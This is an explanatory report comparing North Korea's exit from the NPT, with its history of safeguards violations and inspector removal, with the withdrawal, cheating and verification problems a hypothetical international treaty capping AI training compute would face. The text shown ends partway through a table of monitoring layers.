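# What North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty teaches about withdrawal from an international AI agreement

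## What did North Korea do, and what would an AI agreement restrict?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear arms. It entered into force in 1970, and almost every state has joined it, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. No other member has announced its withdrawal.

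Some researchers and politicians want an AI agreement, a binding agreement between states to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). None is in force, but drafts exist, and anyone who drafts one has to decide how a state may leave it. Drafters cite North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the precedent. How good a precedent it is depends on what North Korea did, in what order and under which rule, and on what an AI agreement would forbid.

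### The bargain and its exit clause

The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises not to build or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these states keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, with help from states that already have it, and all members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty restricts the spread of nuclear weapons because, according to its preamble, their spread "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

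The bargain only works if outsiders can tell a power programme from a weapons programme, which is hard because much of the equipment is the same. A reactor running on uranium produces plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate for a bomb. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium. So the treaty requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state declares what nuclear material it holds and where, and the agency checks the declaration with measurements, seals, cameras and inspections. The IAEA can't physically stop a state from breaking its safeguards agreement. If its Board of Governors, a committee of member states, finds a violation, it reports this to the UN Security Council.

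Safeguards give other governments time to respond. Specialists use "breakout" to mean a push, open or secret, for the capability that a treaty forbids, and "breakout time" to mean how long that push takes. If inspectors notice missing plutonium while the bomb is still a year away, other governments have a year to act.

A state can also leave the treaty. Article X lets a party leave if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk (quoted in Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). It must give all other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events. This notice period is the time between announcing a withdrawal and being legally free of the treaty.

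Under Article X, the withdrawing state itself "decides" whether the events are extraordinary and whether its supreme interests are at stake. It must inform the Security Council, but it doesn't need the Council's consent and doesn't have to be in good standing when it leaves. The remaining constraints are a delay and a duty to give reasons, and the duty to give reasons has a poor record. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Christer Ahlström of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute examined North Korea's exit alongside the American withdrawal from a bilateral missile-defence treaty in 2002, which used a similar clause. Ahlström concluded that the required explanation had moderated neither government, and found none of their arguments persuasive.

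### From accession to the first test

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had offered it power reactors. The treaty allowed roughly eighteen months for a safeguards agreement, but North Korea's did not enter into force until 10 April 1992, more than six years after it joined. Inspectors arrived that spring and soon found that the country's plutonium declaration didn't match their samples. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites. North Korea responded on 12 March 1993 by giving notice of withdrawal, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and what it considered the agency's bias.

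The notice would have taken effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after talks with the United States in New York, North Korea announced that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. It did not say it was cancelling the notice, a distinction that later became important.

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium-producing reactor and its separation plant at Yongbyon, under IAEA monitoring, and promised to remain a party to the NPT. The United States agreed to arrange two modern power reactors, and deliveries of heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was running. The deal held, with delays and complaints on both sides, until October 2002, when American officials confronted North Korea over a suspected secret programme to enrich uranium. The fuel shipments stopped soon afterwards. In December North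 Korea broke the seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors.

On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day. It said its nuclear activities would, at that stage, serve only peaceful purposes such as generating electricity. It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and only then did the Security Council impose sanctions on its nuclear programme. Other states thus had three years and nine months between the announcement and the test in which they could have responded to the exit itself. This interval doesn't measure breakout time, because much of the work predated the announcement.

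North Korea argued that only one day of the three-month notice period remained because it had already served the rest in 1993. On this reading, suspending the withdrawal had paused the notice period with a day left, and North Korea could resume it without giving anyone new notice. Ahlström likewise describes the move as the end of a ten-year "moratorium" on the 1993 withdrawal.

Whether the exit was valid is still disputed. Critics argue that Article X does not provide for suspending a withdrawal notice, so North Korea had to give the other parties a new three months' notice and a new statement of reasons. North Korea maintains that it had no further obligation to them.

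The institutions that might have settled the matter did not settle it. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the IAEA's Board resolved on 12 February 2003 that North Korea was "in further non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, but the treaty's members issued no statement on the withdrawal at the time. The Board's wording suggests that North Korea still had obligations, but this is weak evidence on the legal point because the Board was dealing with safeguards, not ruling on Article X. Press accounts also disagree on the date of withdrawal. The Korea Herald's *North Korea says it is not bound by NPT* places the declaration in 1993, whereas The New Indian Express' *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* describes a threat to withdraw in 1993 and a formal exit in 2003.

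North Korea itself says the NPT does not bind it. The treaty's members meet roughly every five years to review it, and the eleventh of these conferences opened in New York on 27 April 2026. When delegates there raised the North Korean programme, the country's ambassador to the UN, Kim Song, replied in a statement that the state news agency carried on 7 May. Gokmen (2026), in *North Korea says it's not bound to any treaty on non-proliferation*, quotes him as saying that "the DPRK [North Korea] is not bound by the NPT in any case". Kim added that the constitution now enshrines the country's nuclear status. By then North Korea had conducted six nuclear tests, and outside observers estimated that it had dozens of warheads.

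The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members, took the opposite position that September. The Korea Times' *N. Korea rejects IAEA resolution, vows to maintain nuclear force* (2026) reports that the conference reaffirmed that North Korea cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the treaty reserves that status for states that tested before 1967, so North Korea couldn't have it inside or outside the treaty. The resolution doesn't settle when, or whether, North Korea ceased to be a member.

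### What an AI agreement would limit

The NPT controls nuclear material, and the nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations that adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The total number of operations is called training compute and is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More training compute has generally produced more capable models, so most draft AI agreements propose to cap it.

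In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published the strictest draft agreement so far. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty times the proposed limit. The cap would therefore rule out training runs of a size that companies had already carried out more than two years before the draft appeared.

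Training compute cannot be observed from outside a building, however, so drafters turn to chips. The compute used in training is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds they run. Anyone who knows how many chips a site holds can therefore work out the most it could have computed in a given time. The MIRI draft would require any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s to sit in a monitored facility (the H100 is a chip for AI data centres that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022). An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. Sixteen of them would therefore perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would need about five years to complete one forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP.

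Chips have other advantages for an inspector. They're physical objects, and large numbers of them need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. They also come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors can compare the chips they find with records and notice if any are missing, much as they do with plutonium. This doesn't work for data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, because someone can copy them onto a drive in minutes and leave the originals in place.

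Governments already act on this logic, though so far as rivals. Washington restricts which processors China may buy, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes how it has extended the controls to overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations could rent restricted hardware without owning it. That loophole would matter to an AI agreement too, because counting only the chips a country owns would miss the ones it rents. The supply chain may also not stay narrow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, an effort he called "many years behind". He had an interest in saying so. If China does catch up, inspectors will also have to watch suppliers that answer to Beijing.

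Restricting chips alone wouldn't be enough. The nuclear comparison is weaker here, because physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb and nobody has found a comparable minimum for AI. Researchers keep discovering ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a cap that is safe one year may be too loose a few years later. For this reason the MIRI draft would also restrict some research, chiefly work on more efficient training and work that would help a developer evade monitoring. This is the most intrusive part of the proposal and surely the hardest to check, because the forbidden activity may consist of a few people thinking and running small experiments. The NPT has no real counterpart to this restriction, since it forbids states to manufacture weapons but doesn't restrict physics research.

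Breakout from an AI agreement would be an attempt to train a model beyond the cap, either in a hidden data centre or openly after withdrawal.

### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

No AI agreement that governments have made so far comes close to this. In the United States, the main instrument is a voluntary accord that President Donald Trump and six technology companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies regulate themselves under it. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies promised to have both an internal team and an outside auditor checking the safety of their models by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and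 will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The published milestones cover oversight and don't limit how much anyone may train. Apart from the US government, all the signatories are companies.

The most important channel between states is the one between Washington and Beijing. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month made the talks regular. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, announced an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue",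 according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American name is misleading because US officials have taken to using "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue needn't be about the systems that the MIRI draft is meant to prevent.

Before the November round, Bessent said the talks were meant to help the two sides avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and warn each other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports these aims and his caution that neither side should have illusions about their differences. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described a warm mood but an unresolved dispute over chips and export controls. The Taiwanese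 news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November.

The most concrete result of Shenzhen was about weapons. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A spoken understanding of this kind can lapse without notice or a statement of reasons, and perhaps without a date on which the other side could say that it had ended.

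The United Nations is at an even earlier stage. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that at a summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks and complained that governments are playing catch-up. States have talked at the UN about autonomous weapons since 2013. A binding treaty on those weapons would be far narrower than a cap on AI development, but even that effort recently suffered a setback, which Goldberg discusses with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

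No state is party to a binding cap on AI, so there is no exit clause to invoke. Some politicians want that to change, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress whom VOA quotes, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Any worthwhile agreement would need the United States to sign. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that AI needs watching, but he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

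## Was North Korea's exit the last step of earlier cheating, and would an AI exit be?

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, fifteen days after the IAEA's Board demanded access to two suspicious sites. It completed its exit in January 2003, three months after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. Both moves followed an accusation, but the evidence behind the two accusations differed greatly. An exit that follows an accusation may also have other causes.

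### How the IAEA caught the false declaration

On 4 May 1992 North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report, the list of nuclear material that a state submits when its safeguards begin. The country claimed to have separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, puts the declared amount at about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb.

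Inspectors at the separation plant took samples of the declared plutonium and the waste, and smears from the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle freshly purified plutonium. They could date the smears because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly decays into another element, americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the amount in a smear shows how long ago someone purified the plutonium. The smears indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

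The waste contradicted North Korea's declaration in a second way. The longer fuel spends in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Plutonium from one batch of rods should have the same share in the product and in the waste, but the shares differed. North Korea must therefore have processed fuel it hadn't declared, and the declared plutonium must have left waste that inspectors hadn't seen. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the two samples were like gloves that don't match, and that there should be two more gloves somewhere (IAEA, 1993).

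North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 laboratory experiment had mixed with the newer waste. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this kind of explanation could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

None of this showed how much plutonium was missing. Blix told the Council that the analysis couldn't distinguish grams from kilograms. The often-quoted range of 7 to 14 kilograms comes from a separate calculation by Albright. The reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload between half and all of its 50 tonnes of fuel. The isotopes in the samples suggested that each tonne held 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium, so 25 to 50 tonnes would hold 7 to 14 kilograms. After losses in processing, North Korea might have had 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. This is an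 estimate of what North Korea could have taken, but *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) presents the same range as plutonium it had already separated.

The missing waste could have settled the question. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon. Somebody had covered one with earth and planted trees on it. The other was a building with its lower storey hidden behind banks of soil. Two IAEA officials had walked through that building in September 1992, before they saw the pictures, and their hosts had told them it had only one storey.

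North Korea said both sites were military and refused access. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA requested a "special inspection", a power it had never before used against an undeclared site, and on 25 February the Board backed the request. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March, before the Board formally found it in non-compliance on 1 April. A rule that penalised withdrawal only by states already found in violation would therefore not have applied to North Korea when it gave notice.

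North Korea then destroyed some of the remaining evidence. When the reactor needed new fuel in 1994, the IAEA wanted to take rods from known positions in the core to find out whether they had been there since 1986. North Korea unloaded the fuel in under a month without keeping track of the rods' positions. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, writes that this made it virtually impossible to reconstruct the core's history.

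### The enrichment charge of 2002

There was less public evidence for the uranium charge. In early October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly told officials in Pyongyang that he had intelligence on a secret enrichment programme. Kelly later said that Kang Sok Ju, the first vice foreign minister, had admitted to the programme. *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Kerr, 2002) reported Kelly's account at the time. North Korea consistently denied having such a programme (KPBS, 2007).

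In 2007 the chief US intelligence officer for North Korea, Joseph DeTrani, told a Senate committee that he had "high confidence" that the country had acquired materials for enrichment but only "mid-confidence" that a programme existed. The Irish Times' *US officials uncertain about N Korea's nuclear capability* treated this as an admission that Washington might have been mistaken. DeTrani objected that all the agencies had at least moderate confidence that the effort was continuing, according to AFP's *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program* (2007). Other officials told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that North Korea had clearly obtained centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, in mid-2002. But the Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that US intelligence did not know where the programme was and had grown less sure of its scope. Selig Harrison's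 *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005) called the American charge a worst-case assessment based on "limited, inconclusive intelligence".

The purchases are fairly well established, but the evidence doesn't establish that North Korea had a working enrichment plant in 2002. It did eventually learn to enrich uranium. Park and Glaser (2024), in *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production*, describe a reactor that has run since October 2023 on fuel the country enriched itself, but that is weak evidence of what it could do two decades earlier.

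The charge still led to the end of the oil deliveries and the Agreed Framework, and so of the freeze on the plutonium programme, which was better documented than the uranium one. The device that North Korea tested in 2006 used plutonium. The American decision is defensible, since a freeze on plutonium is worth much less if the other party is building a second route to the bomb. But it shows that confronting a suspected cheat on middling evidence can end restraints that are working. AI inspectors would often face this problem, because it is easier to learn that a front company bought chips than to learn what anyone ran on them.

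### Legal cover, bargaining or fear

A common view in Washington is that North Korea left to give legal cover to a weapons programme it already had. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, takes this view in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, which describes a state that left after being exposed as a cheat for the second time. The order of events fits, because the undeclared plutonium work preceded every grievance that North Korea later raised about the Agreed Framework. North Korea's statement of 10 January 2003 also fits. It declared the country "totally free" of its safeguards agreement and promised peaceful activities only "at this stage" (KCNA, *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, 2003). By early 2005 North Korea was saying openly that it had nuclear weapons. But the legal cover had little practical value, because North Korea had already expelled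 the inspectors and restarted its programme while still a member.

The exit may instead have been a bargaining move. This is the better explanation of the 1993 notice, which Peh and Park interpret as an attempt to create a crisis and force Washington into direct talks. The notice led to those talks and then to the Agreed Framework. The 2003 statement also made an offer: if the United States dropped its hostile policy, North Korea might prove through a separate bilateral arrangement that it was making no weapons. But North Korea didn't suspend its exit this time, and it later separated plutonium from the fuel it had stored at Yongbyon. Perhaps it had stopped bargaining, or perhaps nobody offered what it wanted.

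North Korea says it left because it faced a threat and the Americans had broken their side of the deal. The statement says that President George W. Bush had placed the country in an "axis of evil", made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack and cut off its oil. In a longer account twelve days later, KCNA (2003) said that the contract for the two reactors came almost eight months late, that ground was broken only in August 1997, and that by the target year of 2003 there was little on the site beyond basic preparation. KCNA is a state news agency making its government's case, and in the same account it denies that the discrepancies of 1992 were real. But the fear of attack had some basis. Peh and Park recount that the Clinton administration considered air strikes on North Korea's nuclear installations in 1994. Ford answers that North Korea didn't need a bomb to deter an invasion, because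 its conventional, chemical and biological threat to Seoul had done so for decades.

A Foreign Policy In Focus analysis from before the treaty's 2005 review conference calls the leadership's intentions "essentially unknowable" and suggests that the leaders themselves may not have decided. That seems right for 2003. The broken deal can't explain plutonium work that began in 1989, but it may well explain why North Korea left when it did. The cheating had already made an exit possible and useful, and with the oil shipments stopped and the reactors unbuilt, North Korea had little to lose by leaving.

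### Did the alarm work?

Peh and Park propose judging the treaty and the IAEA by whether they detect violations and report them credibly, since neither can enforce compliance. By that standard, the system worked as a "useful alarm" in North Korea's case, which many accounts treat as the treaty's great failure. The Security Council's resolution of May 1993 relied on the IAEA Board's finding, which carried more weight internationally than one government's accusation would have.

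The claim is hard to refute as it stands, because if detection alone counts as success, North Korea's bomb cannot count against the treaty. A fairer test is what other states gained from the warning, and in the 1990s they gained a lot. The Agreed Framework stopped North Korea from finishing two larger reactors. Albright estimated that the smaller one could have produced 40 to 53 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for eight to ten bombs. But the other states also gave up a lot. Fischer notes that the agreement postponed any inspection of the two waste sites by at least five years, and North Korea never accounted for the missing plutonium.

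The alarm also depended on outside help. The IAEA learned of the waste sites from American satellites, and it did not discover the enrichment effort because the Agreed Framework confined its inspectors to the frozen facilities. Peh and Park concede this last point, but their study ends with the withdrawal, which is the hardest case for their argument. North Korea announced its exit in early 2003, so nobody needed to detect it, yet no sanctions followed until its nuclear test. An alarm is useful if somebody is able and willing to act on it in time, as the United States was in 1993.

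### What evidence would an AI cheat leave?

The isotopes were good evidence because the forbidden work produced them and North Korea couldn't change them afterwards. Inspectors of an AI agreement would want similar evidence, but the kinds available vary a lot in quality.

Chip accounts are the closest AI equivalent to the isotope evidence from North Korea. If inspectors found fewer chips in a state than the records listed, the shortfall would show that something was wrong, but not how much forbidden work had been done. A thousand missing chips might be in a secret data centre or a warehouse, or they might have been scrapped.

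Electricity use is harder to hide than chips, but it reveals only large projects. At the speeds given earlier, a thousand Nvidia H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed cap, in about 29 days. With servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. A run on the scale of GPT-4 would need twenty times as many chips to finish in the same time and would draw about 30 megawatts, which is much easier to notice.

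Training records would let inspectors check a declared site more closely. They could subtract the computation used in declared runs from the most the site's chips could have done, and ask the operator about the difference. But computer logs, unlike isotopes, are easy to forge. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, discusses on-chip mechanisms that could make the records trustworthy without exposing commercial or state secrets. He considers this plausible but in need of more research. Ordinary chips keep no lasting record of past jobs, so inspectors who arrived after a secret run might find no evidence of when it took place.

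The remaining way to learn of a hidden project is from people. A large training project needs engineers, suppliers and managers, and any of them may talk. In 2002, opposition groups revealed two hidden nuclear sites in Iran before the IAEA had found them. How much one can rely on people talking depends on the country, because a whistleblower in Pyongyang risks far more than the lawsuit one would risk in California.

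Algorithmic research leaves the least evidence of all, with no equivalent of the 200 cubic metres of waste. A few researchers can discover a more efficient way to train models through small experiments, well below any plausible cap, and carry the result in their heads. Such a discovery may be worth as much as a hall full of chips. Baker notes that a compute threshold would ideally keep up with such progress, but inspectors who didn't know about the discovery wouldn't know the threshold needed changing.

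### Confess, stall or leave

A state that has been caught cheating can confess, stall or leave, and nuclear history has examples of each.

A state that has cheated can confess most easily early on. Blix told the Security Council that errors in initial reports are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up, so in the summer of 1992 North Korea could have claimed to find more plutonium and corrected its figures. Libya went much further in 2003 by reversing its policy and accepting intrusive verification. A state has most reason to confess if it expects inspectors to discover the truth anyway, its project is far from finished and it would gain something by being honest. An AI agreement could encourage confession by letting states correct their chip declarations without penalty for a limited time. If the amnesty is too generous, however, a state can cheat first and confess only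 when inspectors get close.

Stalling makes sense when the project will finish before the investigation does. Iran's hidden sites, for example, became public in August 2002, but the first UN sanctions came only in 2006, a delay that Peh and Park attribute to obstruction and geopolitics. An AI cheat would be more tempted to stall. The IAEA first noticed discrepancies in North Korea's report in the summer of 1992 and reached its finding the following April. A large training run takes weeks or months, so it could easily finish during a dispute of that length, and the cheat could use the time to delete records and move chips.

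Leaving is the most conspicuous choice, because it leads every other government to expect the worst. It becomes attractive when inspectors are about to find something decisive, when membership no longer brings much benefit, and when the state expects a weak response. Under an AI agreement, the decision would also depend heavily on access to chips. A state that relies on foreign chips risks losing its supply as soon as it gives notice, so it would rather stall or stockpile first. A state that makes its own chips, or already has enough, can leave sooner.

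### Cheats who never need to leave

The comparison with North Korea has a serious weakness, because a state that secretly reaches the forbidden capability has no need to withdraw. Most withdrawals will therefore come from states that were caught cheating, states that cheated but hadn't yet reached the capability, and states that left for unrelated reasons.

Suppose ten states cheat on an AI agreement. Inspectors catch six before they finish, and two of those six leave. The other four finish undetected and remain members in apparent good standing. Someone who studied only the two exits would conclude that inspectors catch cheats in time, although four of the ten were never caught. The nuclear record has a similar gap. Baker reports that inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though all the weapons programmes involved came to light or ended before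 they produced a bomb. He also finds no *known* major failures in the strongest inspection systems, but that doesn't rule out failures that stayed hidden.

Secrecy is probably more useful in AI than in nuclear weapons. A bomb deters only people who know about it, so a state that wants deterrence must reveal its bomb sooner or later, as North Korea did. A forbidden AI model could write software, plan military operations or help design its successor while it stayed hidden. A government that wanted to sell the model or use it across its economy would have trouble explaining where it came from, but one that mainly wanted a military or scientific lead might never announce anything.

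Notice of withdrawal is mild evidence that the state has not yet finished, because a state that had already cheated successfully would have little reason to give notice. A response may therefore still be worth making. The time left for it depends on the state's head start, meaning how much of the breakout time it saved by working before it announced its exit. If breakout takes twelve months from scratch and the state has a nine-month head start, other states have three months to act, whatever notice period the treaty sets.

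Outsiders could measure part of North Korea's head start, the fuel it had unloaded in 1994. That fuel sat under IAEA seals until December 2002, and Albright estimated that it contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium. It came from a reactor North Korea had declared, so a head start doesn't have to come from cheating. Cheating added an amount that outsiders could not measure, somewhere between a few grams and 13 kilograms of plutonium that had already been separated. At the top of that range, North Korea might have had enough material for a bomb before it first gave notice of withdrawal.

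An AI head start would similarly combine lawful and hidden work. A state could lawfully train a model up to the cap, save it, and resume training after leaving. If its target were ten times the cap, it would already have done a tenth of the work. Hidden chips would save more time, and an unreported algorithmic discovery might save the most. If a forbidden run would take a year with publicly known methods, a secret threefold gain in efficiency would cut it to four months, and inspectors could count every chip in the country without detecting that gain.

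## What went unseen once the inspectors left, and what would go unseen in AI?

When North Korea announced its exit on 10 January 2003, it had no inspectors and no working IAEA cameras in the country. Outsiders had been losing sight of its nuclear programme for ten years, almost entirely while it was still a member of the treaty. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says that a safeguards agreement stays in force for as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so in the agency's view North Korea owed it full access throughout.

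### How the monitoring shrank

North Korea first cut back inspectors' access during the crisis of 1993, when it let them in only to look after cameras and seals and do maintenance. That December, the IAEA's director general told the Board that these limited visits no longer gave any meaningful assurance that even the declared plants were being used peacefully.

In May 1994 North Korea refuelled the Yongbyon reactor and jumbled the fuel rods, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of past production. On 10 June the Board found that the country was "continuing to widen its non-compliance" and suspended all technical aid except medical aid. Three days later North Korea gave up its membership of the IAEA, which is separate from the NPT, and claimed that it no longer had to admit inspectors. But outsiders still knew that about 8,000 rods lay in a cooling pond at the reactor, and nobody could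 use them to make a bomb without moving them first.

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 gave inspectors a continuous presence at Yongbyon until December 2002, but narrowed their job mainly to monitoring a freeze on five facilities: the reactor, the separation plant, the fuel factory and two unfinished larger reactors. The IAEA later said that fifteen cameras ran day and night at Yongbyon, and that the two inspectors on site at any time could carry out surprise inspections within an hour. This monitoring of the frozen sites was good, but there was little elsewhere. A few minor facilities stayed under ordinary safeguards, but the agency couldn't look for undeclared ones. It held seventeen rounds of technical talks with North Korea and worked out in September 2000 that checking the country's 1992 declaration would take three to four years. North Korea never agreed even to discuss that work.

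The last stage of the inspectors' removal took nineteen days. The IAEA's report to its Board, *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), describes the steps. On 12 December North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise do so itself. On 21 December it cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day it cut those on the pond with the 8,000 rods, and by 24 December it had cut those at the fuel factory and the separation plant. Staff covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, an IAEA spokesman could still report on 26 December that North Korea had begun moving fresh fuel into the reactor. North Korea ordered the inspectors to leave the next day, and the last two flew out on 31 December with the cut seals and the camera tapes.

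North Korea's legal exit, ten days after the inspectors left, changed almost nothing about what outsiders could see. If an agreement lets the other parties respond only after a state gives notice of withdrawal, a state that copies North Korea will already have ended monitoring by the time they are entitled to act.

### What outsiders learned afterwards, and what they missed

After the inspectors left, other governments relied on satellite images, spies and what North Korea chose to show. Satellites can't take samples from inside a building. Peh and Park point out that the isotope measurements which exposed North Korea's false 1992 declaration required material that inspectors had collected by hand.

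Some of the best information came from guided tours. In January 2004 North Korea showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a sample of plutonium metal made from the stored rods. The sample was valuable evidence, but his hosts had selected it. In *Return trip to North Korea*, his slides for a later talk, Hecker (2010) wrote that his hosts "had a specific message for each visit".

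Inspectors came back in July 2007 under a new deal, confirmed that five facilities had shut down, and left again on 16 April 2009 when North Korea ended all cooperation. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes what Hecker saw when North Korea invited him back in November 2010. His guides took him into a building that he had toured in February 2008, when it was a workshop for fuel rods. It now held a modern enrichment plant, which they said had 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker calculated that, at the capacity they claimed, the plant could make two tonnes of reactor fuel a year or, after some replumbing, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for perhaps one or two bombs.

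Analysts had missed the enrichment plant, even though North Korea had publicly admitted to enriching uranium in June 2009 and told the Security Council that September that its experiments were nearly complete. Hecker expected to find a "couple of dozen" centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010). A North Korean official reminded him that nobody had believed the announcement.

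Satellites did detect the other new project at Yongbyon, a small power reactor. North Korea said it began construction in July 2010, and analysts had already found the site on satellite images by the time Hecker arrived. The pit, 40 metres by 50 and 7 metres deep, was easy to see from above. On similar images, the enrichment plant appeared only as a long building with a blue roof.

North Korea said that work on the plant began in April 2009, which fits Hecker's earlier visit, so the gap in inspections that hid it was the one that began when inspectors left for the second time. Intelligence agencies may have known more than they published. North Korea probably wanted the plant to be found. Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea's Mixed Messages* (2010) argues that anyone who puts a new facility at Yongbyon is preparing to show it, and cites a new guest house there as further evidence. If so, outsiders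 missed a plant that North Korea was happy to reveal, at the country's most closely photographed nuclear site. Hecker worried most about a second plant elsewhere, set up to make bomb material.

### Which layers of AI monitoring would survive an exit?

The MIRI draft described earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains an unusually complete plan for monitoring an AI agreement, which combines six layers. Most of the table's readiness judgments come from Scher and colleagues, who advocate the agreement and so have some reason to be optimistic. They still call research on AI verification "nascent".

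| Layer | What it shows | Does it need the state's consent? | What remains the day after an exit | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where each large cluster is and which chips it holds | Yes | The last copy, up to 90 days old | Ordinary record-keeping, but small clusters are hard to find |
| Supply-chain tracking | New chips, from factory to data centre | Only that of states with factories | Tracking of imports, but not of home-made chips | Feasible while suppliers are few |
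| On-site inspectors | Whether the chips run the jobs that the operator declared | Yes | Their past reports | Possible now, but intrusive |
| Devices on or near chips | Power, heat, data traffic and perhaps the type of job | Yes | Little or nothing once the state disconnects them | Simple sensors exist; secure chips are two to five years off |
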